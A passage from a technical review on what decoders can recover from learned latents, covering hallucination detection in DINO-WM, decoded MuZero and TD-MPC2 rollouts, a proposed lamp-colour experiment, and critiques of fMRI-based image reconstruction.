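In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) look for errors in the latent itself. They call a predicted latent a hallucination if the environment could not have produced it from the current state and action, for example because an agent has passed through a wall. Their method works on a frozen DINO-WM, whose latent is a grid of 196 vectors, and uses a decoder only to illustrate the results.

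MEND learns from pairs of consecutive latents, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, encoded from real frames. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to the second latent and trains a network $s_\theta$ to point back towards the original. The loss is

$$\sigma^2\,\Big\lVert s_\theta(z_{t+1}+\sigma\epsilon \mid z_t,\sigma)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The network never trains on the world model's predictions. To check a prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$, the program gives it to the network together with the current latent. When $\sigma$ is small, a latent at distance $r$ from the nearest valid next latent gets an output of length about $r/\sigma^2$, so a long output means the prediction is far from any valid next latent. The output has a separate vector for each patch, and the lengths of these vectors show which parts of the prediction are wrong. Moving the prediction a short distance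 along the output partly corrects it.

MEND was tested on two navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. A prediction counted as bad if its latent error was above the median, and the test measured how often a bad prediction got a higher score than a good one. Chance would be 0.50. MEND reached 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, while a simpler method that fits a single Gaussian distribution to valid latents reached 0.65 and 0.63. Half of all predictions are bad by this definition, so the test shows that MEND can recognize larger errors, but not necessarily impossible scenes.

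MEND could also show which patches were wrong. On this measure, where chance is again 0.50, it scored 0.71 for Wall and 0.87 for PointMaze. In PointMaze the score barely changed as the rollout continued, although the total error more than doubled. By step 17 of one rollout, the decoded picture showed the agent in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited. The scene looked normal, but MEND's output was largest at the patches that were wrong. Errors become more concentrated in long rollouts. The worst fifth of the patches accounts for about a third of the total error after one step, but over 80 per cent in long rollouts.

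Correction helped much less. One correction reduced the latent error by 6.4 per cent on Wall and 3.0 per cent on PointMaze, though it improved nearly every prediction. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that MEND can remove only the part of an error that takes the latent away from the set of valid states. It cannot correct a prediction that has moved within that set, to a state the agent could have reached but did not.

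Detection has the same limit, because MEND checks whether some action could lead from the current state to the predicted one, not whether the chosen action would. Giving the network the action left its score on Wall at 0.80. A separate test, which inferred the action from the two latents and compared it with the real one, did no better than chance. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute this to the world model's use of the action in making predictions, which keeps even bad ones consistent with that action. A small, regular error in direction, like the rotated arm movements that V-JEPA 2-AC predicted, could therefore produce a normal-looking picture and also pass MEND's check.

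## What can be decoded from agents that model only reward and value?

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM learn to predict the embeddings of whole frames, so there is some reason to expect their latents to describe the whole scene. MuZero is trained only to predict reward, value and policy, so its latents could in principle leave out most of what a viewer would expect to see in a picture.

In symbols, MuZero's three functions are the representation function, $z^{(0)}=h(o_t)$, the dynamics function, $(r^{(k+1)},z^{(k+1)})=g(z^{(k)},a_{t+k})$, and the prediction function, $(p^{(k)},v^{(k)})=f(z^{(k)})$, where $r$ is the predicted reward, $p$ the policy and $v$ the value. During training, the program encodes one observation from recorded play and applies $g$ with the recorded actions for $K$ steps, often five. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce

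$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{p}\big(\pi_{t+k},p^{(k)}\big)+\ell^{v}\big(G_{t+k},v^{(k)}\big)\Big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}\big(u_{t+k},r^{(k)}\big)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that MuZero's search produced at that time step, $G$ is the outcome of the game or an estimate of future reward, and $u$ is the reward received. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta$. No term compares a latent with an observation, or an imagined latent with an encoded one.

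A world model is value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes this equivalence as the aim.

### A lamp that makes no difference

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors, and only the left one leads to a reward. A lamp on the wall is randomly red in half of the episodes and blue in the others. Any sequence of actions brings the same rewards whichever color the lamp is, so the values and the best moves are the same too. An encoder that gives both views the same latent can therefore reach the lowest possible prediction loss.

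That latent contains no information about the lamp's colour. A regression decoder would make the lamp purple by averaging red and blue, while a generative decoder would make it red in half of its samples and blue in the rest. If nearly all lamps were red, the samples would mostly agree, like those of the cow on grass.

If the lamp's colour showed which door led to the reward, the two views would need different policies, and an encoder that merged them would have a higher loss.

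### Why irrelevant detail may survive

Merging the latents of the red and blue views neither raises nor lowers the prediction loss. An untrained network usually gives the two views different latents, because almost any change in its input changes its output. Once $f$ and $g$ have learned to ignore this difference, the prediction errors produce no gradient that would remove it. The weight penalty gradually shrinks connections that don't improve the predictions, but some of the filters that detect doors may also respond to lamps, so the difference may remain.

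Irrelevant detail is less likely to survive in a rollout, since the loss does not train $g$ to copy the lamp's colour from one latent to the next. The network's design can still help preserve such detail. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced a more data-efficient version of MuZero, adds each latent to the output of the dynamics network to keep earlier information.

When *UniZero* (2024) added a reconstruction loss to an agent of this family, performance hardly changed on Pong or on a memory task. The paper infers that the latents mainly encode what the task requires. The result suggests that the agent did not need the reconstruction loss, but it cannot show how much detail the latents hold, because they could contain a lot of irrelevant detail without affecting the score.

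### Encoded and imagined latents can lie apart

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues examined the latents of small MuZero agents directly. One task was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent's input was the car's position and velocity, not an image, and its latent had four numbers. MuZero rescales every latent so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, which leaves two of the four free to vary.

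They encoded the whole range of positions and velocities and projected the latents into three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The range appeared as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. MuZero had largely recovered the car's state without being trained to represent it. But position and velocity together determine how soon the car can reach the goal, so an accurate value estimate depends on both. The result is therefore good evidence that an encoder can learn the state that matters for a task from reward, but it does not show that irrelevant detail survives.

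De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the latent space, first by encoding every real state, and then by encoding only the first state and applying the dynamics function with the same actions. The second, imagined path separated from the first and occupied a different region of the latent space, a result they saw repeatedly across experiments. The loss allows this because $f$ can learn to give the right values in both regions.

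A decoder trained only on encoded observations could therefore fail on MuZero's imagined latents even when those latents work well for planning. A blindfold test by De Vries and colleagues supports this distinction. All the agents still solved MountainCar when they could observe the real state only once every ten steps and had to act on imagined latents in between.

Adding a loss that pulled imagined latents towards encoded ones kept the paths closer together. Agents trained with this loss learned MountainCar faster, but not CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. One such agent still solved MountainCar after 200 steps without an observation, but that test was run only once.

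### Pictures from an ordinary MuZero

The closest thing to a post-hoc image decoder for an ordinary MuZero comes from Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They studied Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. For two of the games, Chaser and Climber, they trained a regression decoder on MuZero's latents and blocked its gradients so that training the decoder did not change the latents. They compared its pictures with those from a second MuZero, in which a reconstruction loss helped shape the latents.

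In Chaser, the picture decoded from the ordinary MuZero's latent for the current frame showed the character in the right place. After five imagined steps, the decoded position was no longer precise, whereas the MuZero trained with reconstruction kept track of it. The character's position affects reward, so a value-equivalent model should have preserved it. Anand and colleagues suggest that reward alone may be too weak a signal to teach a model even the dynamics that matter for the task.

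The decoder could draw the character from the current latent, so the character's small size does not explain the failure. The dynamics function may have lost the character's position, or it may have stored it in a form the decoder could not read, as the separate paths in MountainCar would suggest. The first explanation has some support from scores on new levels, where the average normalized score rose from 0.50 to 0.57 with reconstruction, and to 0.64 when MuZero instead learned to predict its own future latents.

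Reconstruction does not always improve play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that it left MuZero's performance about the same on other tasks but made the model more accurate.

### Five games with a built-in decoder

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made the most detailed study of decoded MuZero latents. They trained agents for Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15 by 15 board) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their decoder $d$ was not post-hoc. It learned together with the agent, whose full loss was

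$$L+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell^{d}\big(o_{t+k},\,d(z^{(k)})\big)+\lambda_c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{c}\big(h(o_{t+k}),\,z^{(k)}\big).$$

The middle term is the reconstruction error for both encoded and imagined latents. The last term, state consistency, pulls each imagined latent towards the encoding of the observation that actually followed. Guei and colleagues set the decoder weight $\lambda_d$ to 1 for the board games and 25 for Atari, where images are harder to reproduce. They used state consistency only for Atari, with $\lambda_c=1$.

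To see whether the decoder affected play, they also trained agents without one ($\lambda_d=0$). The board-game figures are Elo ratings, with the agent without a decoder fixed at 1,000, and the Atari figures are average game scores.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

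Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder makes no significant difference overall. An advantage of 89 Elo points means winning about 62 per cent of games. When they varied the two weights in Go, ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so 89 points is within the ordinary variation between training runs. The Atari agents without a decoder still had the consistency loss, so the comparison does not show how an ordinary MuZero would have played.

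Latents encoded from real observations gave accurate boards for positions from late in training. The Atari pictures had mostly correct outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. Positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely encountered, were decoded less accurately in every game.

The missing ball is a decoder error. MuZero chooses its moves from the latent alone and could not average 359 points in Breakout without tracking the ball, so the latent must contain enough about the ball's position for the agent to hit it. The ball covers only a few of the frame's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the average pixel error. Anand and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem by adding the largest single-pixel error to their own reconstruction loss.

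Guei and colleagues also decoded latents after 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps. Go and Gomoku boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. The team again used principal component analysis, this time to plot whole games as paths. The decoded boards followed the real game closely even when the agent had imagined everything from the first move. The Atari paths matched only when the agent imagined five steps at a time, the length used in training.

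### How much of this applies to an ordinary MuZero?

Gradients from the decoder reached both the encoder and the dynamics function, so training pushed the latents to contain the information needed for reconstruction. The accurate Go boards prove that a MuZero latent can encode the board without making the agent play worse, but not that it would do so without the reconstruction loss. Equal playing strength doesn't settle that question, because value-equivalent models can play equally well with very different latents.

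The failures are more likely than the successes to carry over to an ordinary MuZero. If the dynamics function loses track of moving objects after 20 steps even when it is trained to reproduce them, an ordinary MuZero probably does no better, at least on Atari games of similar difficulty.

In Go, decoded boards were clear at every weight tried for the decoder's loss. Stones appeared in the wrong place only at weights below 1, in a situation where players could repeat captures forever if the rules didn't prevent it. In Breakout, most pictures were wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. State consistency also made the Breakout pictures markedly clearer. Breakout's latents may hold a full picture only when the decoder's loss has enough weight, while Go's hold the board at almost any weight, perhaps because nearly every stone can affect the result. But a lower weight also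 makes the decoder learn more slowly, so the worse Breakout pictures could come from a less well trained decoder. Stopping the decoder's gradients from reaching the rest of the model would separate the two effects.

### Useful values from blurry boards

MuZero chooses a move by building a tree of predicted future positions. Guei and colleagues decoded the latents in one such tree for Gomoku. Legal positions decoded into clear boards. Because MuZero's search has no built-in rules, the tree also contained impossible positions, reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or by playing on after someone had won. These decoded into blurry boards, and Guei and colleagues attribute the blur to the agent's unfamiliarity with such positions.

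Guei and colleagues had the agent imagine up to 100 more moves after Gomoku games had ended. The resulting boards are impossible in a real game, so they have no correct picture, but the agent's value predictions still matched the real result for about the first ten moves. The latents kept information about who had won even when they no longer decoded into a proper board.

The search also averages many values, which can cancel some of the errors. If $\mu_i$ is the true value of move $i$ and $\delta_{i,j}$ is the error in the $j$-th imagined future that begins with it, the average over $n_i$ futures is

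$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,j}.$$

The sum of the errors shrinks if overestimates and underestimates are about equally common. In Go, averaging the values along 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than using a single step, even though individual values are less accurate deeper in the rollout. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently biased in one direction. They did stay within a narrow range, and an error that is the same for every move would not change which move looks best.

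Averaging over more imagined futures does not always improve play. With more futures per move, the agents played Go and Gomoku better and Pong equally well. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number reached the thousands, probably because larger search trees extend further into inaccurate latents. The decoded pictures had also deteriorated sooner in those two games than in the board games, so they were a fair indication of problems with long rollouts, but a poor guide to whether the agent could play well with short ones.

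### TD-MPC2 ties its predictions to observations

TD-MPC2 predicts reward and value too, but its loss also includes the consistency term that ordinary MuZero lacks. For one step, that term is

$$\lVert g(h(o_t),a_t)-h(o_{t+1})\rVert^2 ,$$

with $h$ and $g$ again standing for the encoder and the dynamics function. Training treats $h(o_{t+1})$ as a fixed target and applies the same comparison to longer rollouts. Imagined latents therefore have to stay near encoded ones, and a decoder trained on encodings has a better chance of reading them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds that TD-MPC2 normalizes its latent as a simplicial embedding. This divides the latent into groups of non-negative numbers that each add up to 1. An average of two such latents has the same form, so the format does not rule out a blend of two scenes.

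The reward and value losses keep the latents from collapsing, but they only make the encoder keep information that helps predict reward and value. TD-MPC2 can therefore still drop the lamp. If the encoder keeps the lamp's colour, though, the colour becomes part of the target that the dynamics function must learn to predict.

### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting the next latent must give the same result as letting the environment advance and then encoding the new observation, and different physical states must have different latents. The second condition is stricter than value equivalence, which allows two states to share a latent if the difference between them never affects reward.

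For the first condition they introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. It compares the latent $\hat z_{e,H}$ predicted after $H$ steps of episode $e$ with the latent $z_{e,H}$ encoded from what really happened:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded latent at that step. A perfect model scores 100 per cent, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

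For the second condition, they froze each model and trained small networks to read positions and velocities from its latents. They reported each error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers. Neither test involves decoded pictures.

TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel were trained on three simple simulated tasks, once with the physical state as input and once with images. The table shows the results for CartPole. In this version, the agent has to swing the pole up before balancing it.

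| Model | LRC after 10 steps, state input | LRC after 10 steps, images | Velocity error, state input | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could solve tasks from images even though their rollouts soon became inaccurate. One version of TD-MPC2 received a single image and the true velocities at each observation. It earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned from state input, although its LRC was only 5.0 per cent after 30 steps. The image version of LeWorldModel, by contrast, had accurate ten-step rollouts but earned only 151. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute the low reward to the swing-up taking longer than the rollouts stay useful.

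The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between reward and LRC, because the test episodes used random actions and the models differed in their exposure to them. Half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same random policy, while the other two models learned from their own attempts at the task. But unfamiliar states alone cannot explain TD-MPC2's low score with images, because the state-based version scored 97.4 per cent on the same episodes.

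A low LRC also doesn't always mean that the dynamics are wrong. In a separate simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true physics and added noise only to the encoder. LRC collapsed, but reward could remain high. An encoder that kept an irrelevant, unpredictable detail would similarly lower LRC without harming the agent.

Across the three tasks, positions were easy to read from most latents, with errors of 0 to 7 per cent, while velocity errors were 3 to 22 per cent. A single decoded frame shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so it could look perfect even if the latent had the velocity wrong, and the mistake would appear only in later frames.

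The readout networks seemed to recover velocities only when information about motion was available. When TD-MPC2 received one image instead of three, and so had no information about motion, the velocity error rose to about 131 per cent, worse than the shuffled control. Supplying the true velocities reduced the error to 1.8 per cent.

### A simpler readout for a pendulum

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a readout that is even less able to add information of its own. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 agents to swing up a pendulum, five for each of seven settings. The agents' input was 32 numbers that a fixed random network computed from the pendulum's state. The readout was an affine map, $Wz+b$, from the latent $z$ back to those numbers. Such a map cannot learn complicated regularities, but it also misses anything that the latent encodes nonlinearly.

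Each imagined trajectory received a score for how closely its path followed the true one. A perfect match scores 1, and predicting no motion scores 0. The baseline was a memorizer that looked up the most similar stored observation and replayed what had followed it.

With the standard settings, TD-MPC2 scored 0.60 after five steps and 0.58 after ten, against 0.47 and 0.28 for the memorizer. After 25 steps it scored −0.01, no better than a pendulum that never moves. At ten steps, its advantage over the memorizer was statistically significant for six of the seven settings, so TD-MPC2 had learned more than stored trajectories. But a simulator also scored about 0.58 after Francisco and colleagues multiplied its physical coefficients by random factors, which could reach about 2.7 for gravity. The score also does not penalize a pendulum for following the right path at the wrong speed.

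They next replaced part of a latent with values from another state and compared the predicted response with that of a real simulator. Predicting no response would give a relative error of 1. The standard agents had errors of 1.00 after five steps, 1.61 after ten and 2.09 after 25, and the error was above 1 in every setting after ten and 25 steps.

This evidence against TD-MPC2 is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The team fitted the affine map on states with unusually high speeds, which they had kept out of the agents' training data, and an edited latent may be unlike any that the encoder produces. The agents may respond correctly to ordinary changes of state. The scores for unedited rollouts don't have the second problem, but they also show the predictions failing by 25 steps.

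### Decoded futures in a racing game

*Valdi* (Lindenberg and Chitta, 2026), a relative of TD-MPC2, has a post-hoc image decoder. It replaces TD-MPC2's deterministic dynamics function with a diffusion model, which can generate different futures for the same actions. Lindenberg and Chitta tested it on CarRacing, a driving game with randomly generated tracks. The player sees only the nearby part of the track, so several continuations are possible.

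After the agent was trained, its encoder was frozen and a vision transformer was trained to turn each latent of 64 numbers into a picture. The model then generated 100 futures from the same starting frame and actions, and the final latents were decoded to measure how much the pictures differed. With one diffusion step, the pictures usually showed a single continuation of the track, while with more steps, such as eight, they showed clearly different bends.

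The decoder returns one picture per latent, so these differences must come from the imagined latents. This tests variety more cleanly than sampling from a diffusion decoder, whose randomness would add to the differences. The variety did not help the agent. With more steps it drove slightly worse, although the drop was within the variation between runs.

Lindenberg and Chitta trained each agent's decoder on that agent's own data, and they argue that its pictures therefore faithfully reflect the agent's predictions. This training avoids unfamiliar scenes, but the decoder still learned from encoded frames, not imagined latents. If an imagined latent blended two bends, the decoder could draw an ordinary-looking road. The track is also relevant to reward, so its presence in the pictures is weak evidence about whether the latent keeps irrelevant scenery.

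### An experiment still to be done

No published study appears to have trained a generative image decoder on the frozen latents of an ordinary MuZero or TD-MPC2. In the nearest precedent for testing irrelevant objects, Hegde and colleagues added distractors to robot tasks, but they studied a JEPA and used a regression decoder.

The corridor with the lamp could serve as such an experiment. It would have four doors and a lamp whose colour is chosen at random from four options in each episode. Researchers would train two copies of each agent on images, because an agent that receives only positions and velocities has no picture to recover. For one copy, the lamp's colour would be unrelated to the reward, and for the other it would show which door leads to the reward.

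The researchers would then freeze the agents and train a diffusion decoder for each one on encoded frames. They would train another on latents from five steps into a rollout, since MuZero's imagined latents may occupy a different region of latent space from those of encoded frames. With one frame from each of 400 new episodes and one decoder sample per frame, guessing would give the right lamp colour about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9. A count of 130 would be strong evidence that the latent encodes the colour.

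The copy of the agent that needs the lamp shows whether the decoder can draw the lamp's colour. If the decoder gets the colour right for that copy but does no better than chance for the other, the other copy has probably discarded the colour because it did not need it. If the decoder does no better than chance for both, the decoder is probably at fault. A small classifier trained to name the colour directly from the latent would help to confirm either result, because it does not have to draw a picture.

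As a null control, the researchers would pair every latent with a frame from a different episode and train the decoder again. This decoder should draw equally realistic corridors but get the lamp's colour right only a quarter of the time. A higher figure would mean that the test was leaking information, for example because frames from one episode were in both the training and the test data. The researchers could also compare the trained agent with an untrained encoder. If the untrained encoder's latents revealed the decorative lamp's colour more reliably, training would have removed some of that information.

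The two agents may well differ in rollouts. If TD-MPC2's encoder keeps the decorative colour, the consistency loss trains the dynamics function to carry it forward, whereas MuZero's loss does not. A second version of the experiment could use a lamp that changes colour at random every step. No dynamics function can predict the next colour, so even if TD-MPC2 preserved the steady lamp's colour for five steps, the decoder should do no better than chance on the flickering lamp.

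## How much do images reconstructed from brain activity owe to the brain signal?

Researchers also use generative decoders to turn brain activity into pictures. A volunteer in a scanner looks at a photograph, a program estimates the photograph's features from the scan, and a diffusion model generates a picture from those estimates. The pictures often look convincing. Critics have examined the source of their content more thoroughly than anyone has for the decoders of I-JEPA or robot world models.

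### From a scan to a picture

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a number for each, which gives about 14,000 numbers for the visual areas. A translator, often a linear regression, maps these numbers to the features that an image model would compute from the photograph the person viewed. A generator then turns the features into a picture. Brain data is expensive, so researchers usually fit only the translator to it and use an existing generator.

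Most recent work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Eight people each spent 30 to 40 hours in a scanner looking at up to 10,000 everyday photographs, most of them three times. The 1,000 photographs that all eight people saw are the standard test set, and researchers train on the rest. *Neurons++* (2026), a reconstruction method, still uses this split.

Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto published one of the best-known methods in 2023. Their research centre reports that more than 60 news outlets covered it (CiNet, 2023). One regression uses the brain scan to predict the features of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which give a rough initial picture. Another uses the scan to predict the CLIP features of the viewed photograph's captions. Stable Diffusion then redraws the rough picture, guided by the predicted caption features. The method uses real captions only in training, so at test time everything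 in the final picture comes from the scan or the models' priors.

Brain-Diffuser, which Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen published in the same year, works similarly. It takes the rough picture from a different autoencoder, VDVAE, and also predicts the CLIP features of the photograph itself.

An older method, iCNN (Shen and colleagues, 2019), uses brain activity to predict the features that many layers of VGG19 would compute, then searches for an image with matching features, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did. iCNN uses no captions or diffusion model.

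### The same methods on a different dataset

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) reran all three methods. On NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content of the test photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto's method got the general content right, and iCNN got the main shapes right.

The team then used Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) lists 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs and 40 artificial test images. The two diffusion methods need captions for training, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid crowd workers to write five for each training photograph.

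Both diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the test images much less. Even when the volunteer had looked at a simple geometric shape, the pictures were realistic and looked nothing like it. iCNN produced faithful reconstructions on both datasets, including the shapes.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The critics come from the laboratory that developed iCNN and collected Deeprecon. The diffusion methods may also have failed partly for lack of data, since Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs and NSD has almost 9,000 per person. But iCNN had the same small training set, and a further test avoided the difference in size by using only NSD.

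Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP caption features of the NSD photographs and, judging by eye, found about 40 clusters. They could describe each cluster in a word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test photographs fell into the same clusters, and many test photographs had close matches in the training set, even in layout.

They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data and predicted the features of that cluster's test photographs. The predictions shifted toward other clusters, and for many of the removed clusters, none of the predictions was closest to the correct one. A control with the same number of training photographs but no missing cluster did far better, so the failure came from the missing subject matter rather than the amount of data.

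### Near-zero identification and a score that hides it

In another test, which used the standard NSD split, the team compared the predicted features for each test photograph with the true features of that photograph and of the 8,859 training photographs. With Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features, the test photograph was almost never the closest match.

This is a hard test, because a prediction that correctly captures "giraffe in a field" can still be closer to one of many similar training photographs than to the correct one. The predicted CLIP features don't identify the particular photograph, but they may still describe its general content. Features from the middle layers of VGG19, predicted from the same scans, did moderately well. The scans therefore contained enough information to distinguish many of the photographs, but the CLIP predictions did not capture it.

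The usual score in this field hides such failures. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction only has to be closer to its own photograph than to one other test photograph. Suppose that the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and that a method identifies the category and nothing else. It then guesses when both photographs belong to the same category and succeeds with probability $q$ otherwise, so its expected accuracy is

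$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)q .$$

If the method never confuses categories ($q=1$), it scores 75 per cent with two categories and almost 99 per cent with 40. A method that recovers only the photograph's category can therefore score above 90 per cent.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and presented the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues applied the same procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test photographs, so that the scans no longer corresponded to any photograph. The best of the five pictures could still look like a convincing reconstruction, even when all the features came from shuffled scans.

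Information about the photograph enters this procedure through the selection, because the program compares the candidates with the right answer. A narrow test set makes lucky matches more likely. If there are about 40 kinds of scene, a picture of a randomly chosen kind has roughly a one in 40 chance of matching the photograph's kind. Over 1,000 test photographs, that gives about 25 matches before anyone selects the best of five. The team illustrated the result with selected examples, which show that convincing pictures don't require brain data, but not how often the procedure produces them. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select pictures this way. In a later study, they generated five and chose three at random.

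### The recovery check

Shirakawa and colleagues also ran a recovery check, giving the generator the true features of the test photograph instead of the translator's predictions. Both diffusion methods produced the right kind of scene but not the same scene, while iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals.

The team then decoded each of Brain-Diffuser's feature types separately. The VDVAE features alone gave a picture very similar to the photograph, while the CLIP features gave one that clearly differed from it. The pipeline therefore has enough detail for a faithful picture, but the diffusion model changes that picture when redrawing it, which a better scanner would not fix.

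Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures come largely from classification into familiar categories, followed by hallucination. They add that realism is no longer good evidence of accuracy, because generators can make almost any output look realistic. They still consider such pictures useful for illustrating the meaning decoded from a scan, as long as nobody presents them as what the person saw.

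### Why a regression stays close to its training photographs

The critics trace part of the failure to a property of linear regression that they call output dimension collapse. Suppose there are $N$ training photographs. Stack their scans as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their features as the rows of a matrix $Y$. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights with strength $\lambda$, has the solution

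$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y .$$

For a new scan $x$, the predicted features are

$$\hat y=W^\top x=Y^\top\underbrace{X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x}_{m}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the feature vector of training photograph $i$. The new scan affects only the weights $m_i$, and each weight multiplies a whole feature vector. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training photographs' features and cannot leave their span, the set of all such sums.

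For example, suppose an image model has two features, redness and roundness, and the training set contains only red balls, with features (1, 1), and green cubes, with features (−1, −1). Every prediction of this regression then has the form $(m, m)$. A red cube has features (1, −1), so the regression cannot predict one, however precise the scan. The closest prediction it can make is (0, 0).

The span is a strict limit when there are fewer training photographs than feature dimensions. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, measured its effect on Deeprecon with VGG19 features, which have about a million dimensions. The best possible prediction $\hat y^{*}$ is the point in the span closest to the true features $y$, and the error of any actual prediction splits into two parts:

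$$\lVert\hat y-y\rVert^2=\lVert\hat y-\hat y^{*}\rVert^2+\lVert\hat y^{*}-y\rVert^2 .$$

The second part depends only on the photographs, so the team could compute it without brain data. It made up 70 per cent of the error for natural test photographs and 40 per cent for artificial shapes. Pictures generated from the best possible predictions were about as blurred as those generated from real scans.

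With more photographs than feature dimensions, the span may cover the entire space. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of research on mental imagery, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out that a weaker limit remains, because the penalty in ridge regression favours the directions in which the training features vary most. If those features form clusters, the predictions tend to fall near the clusters. The derivation holds only for linear translators. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that nonlinear ones may be even more prone to the problem because they adapt more closely to their training data.

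A translator can avoid the strict limit by using different voxels for each feature, as iCNN does. It could then predict redness from voxels that respond to colour and roundness from voxels that respond to shape, if the training data allow it to find the right voxels. But Otsuka and colleagues found that selecting voxels this way reduced the error only modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. Voxel selection is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for iCNN's success. Its features and its generator, which passed the recovery check, probably matter too.

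More varied training photographs should also help. In a simulation, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed but spread them over more clusters. The regression never identified new clusters when trained on only a few, but it identified them as reliably as familiar ones when trained on enough. The number of clusters needed grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions rather than exponentially, which makes enough variety a more realistic goal. However, the simulated brain was linear, so we can infer little about real scans from the exact numbers.

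### How much of the scan do the methods use?

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) limited how much information from the scan could reach the generator. A linear map, the bottleneck, compressed the voxels to $L$ numbers, and a second map predicted the generator's features from those numbers alone. They trained both maps together for different values of $L$ and compared the resulting pictures with those from the full method.

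They also proposed a floor and a ceiling for each score. For the floor, they replaced the scans with random numbers and ran the whole procedure, including training, so the pictures reflected only the models' priors. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true features, as in the recovery check. The table shows approximate values for Brain-Diffuser. Higher is better in every row. DreamSim is a similarity measure fitted to human judgements.

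| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Share of the full method's score with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

A later version of Takagi and Nishimoto's method gave similar results. Mayo and colleagues conclude that these methods use relatively little of the brain recording and get much of the detail from the diffusion model's prior.

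The percentages understate the harm done by the bottleneck because they are measured from zero rather than from the floor of 0.48. If the full method had a CLIP similarity of 0.80, for example, 95 per cent of that would be 0.76. The brain signal's contribution above the floor would fall from 0.32 to 0.28, so the bottleneck would keep about 88 per cent of it.

Each of the 50 numbers is also a weighted sum over all the voxels, so it can be much less noisy than a single voxel. Choosing one of 40 clusters takes about 5 bits, and choosing one of 9,000 photographs takes about 13. Even if noise left only two distinguishable levels per number, 50 numbers could carry up to 50 bits. The bottleneck result would therefore look much the same whether the method recognized only the kind of scene or the exact photograph.

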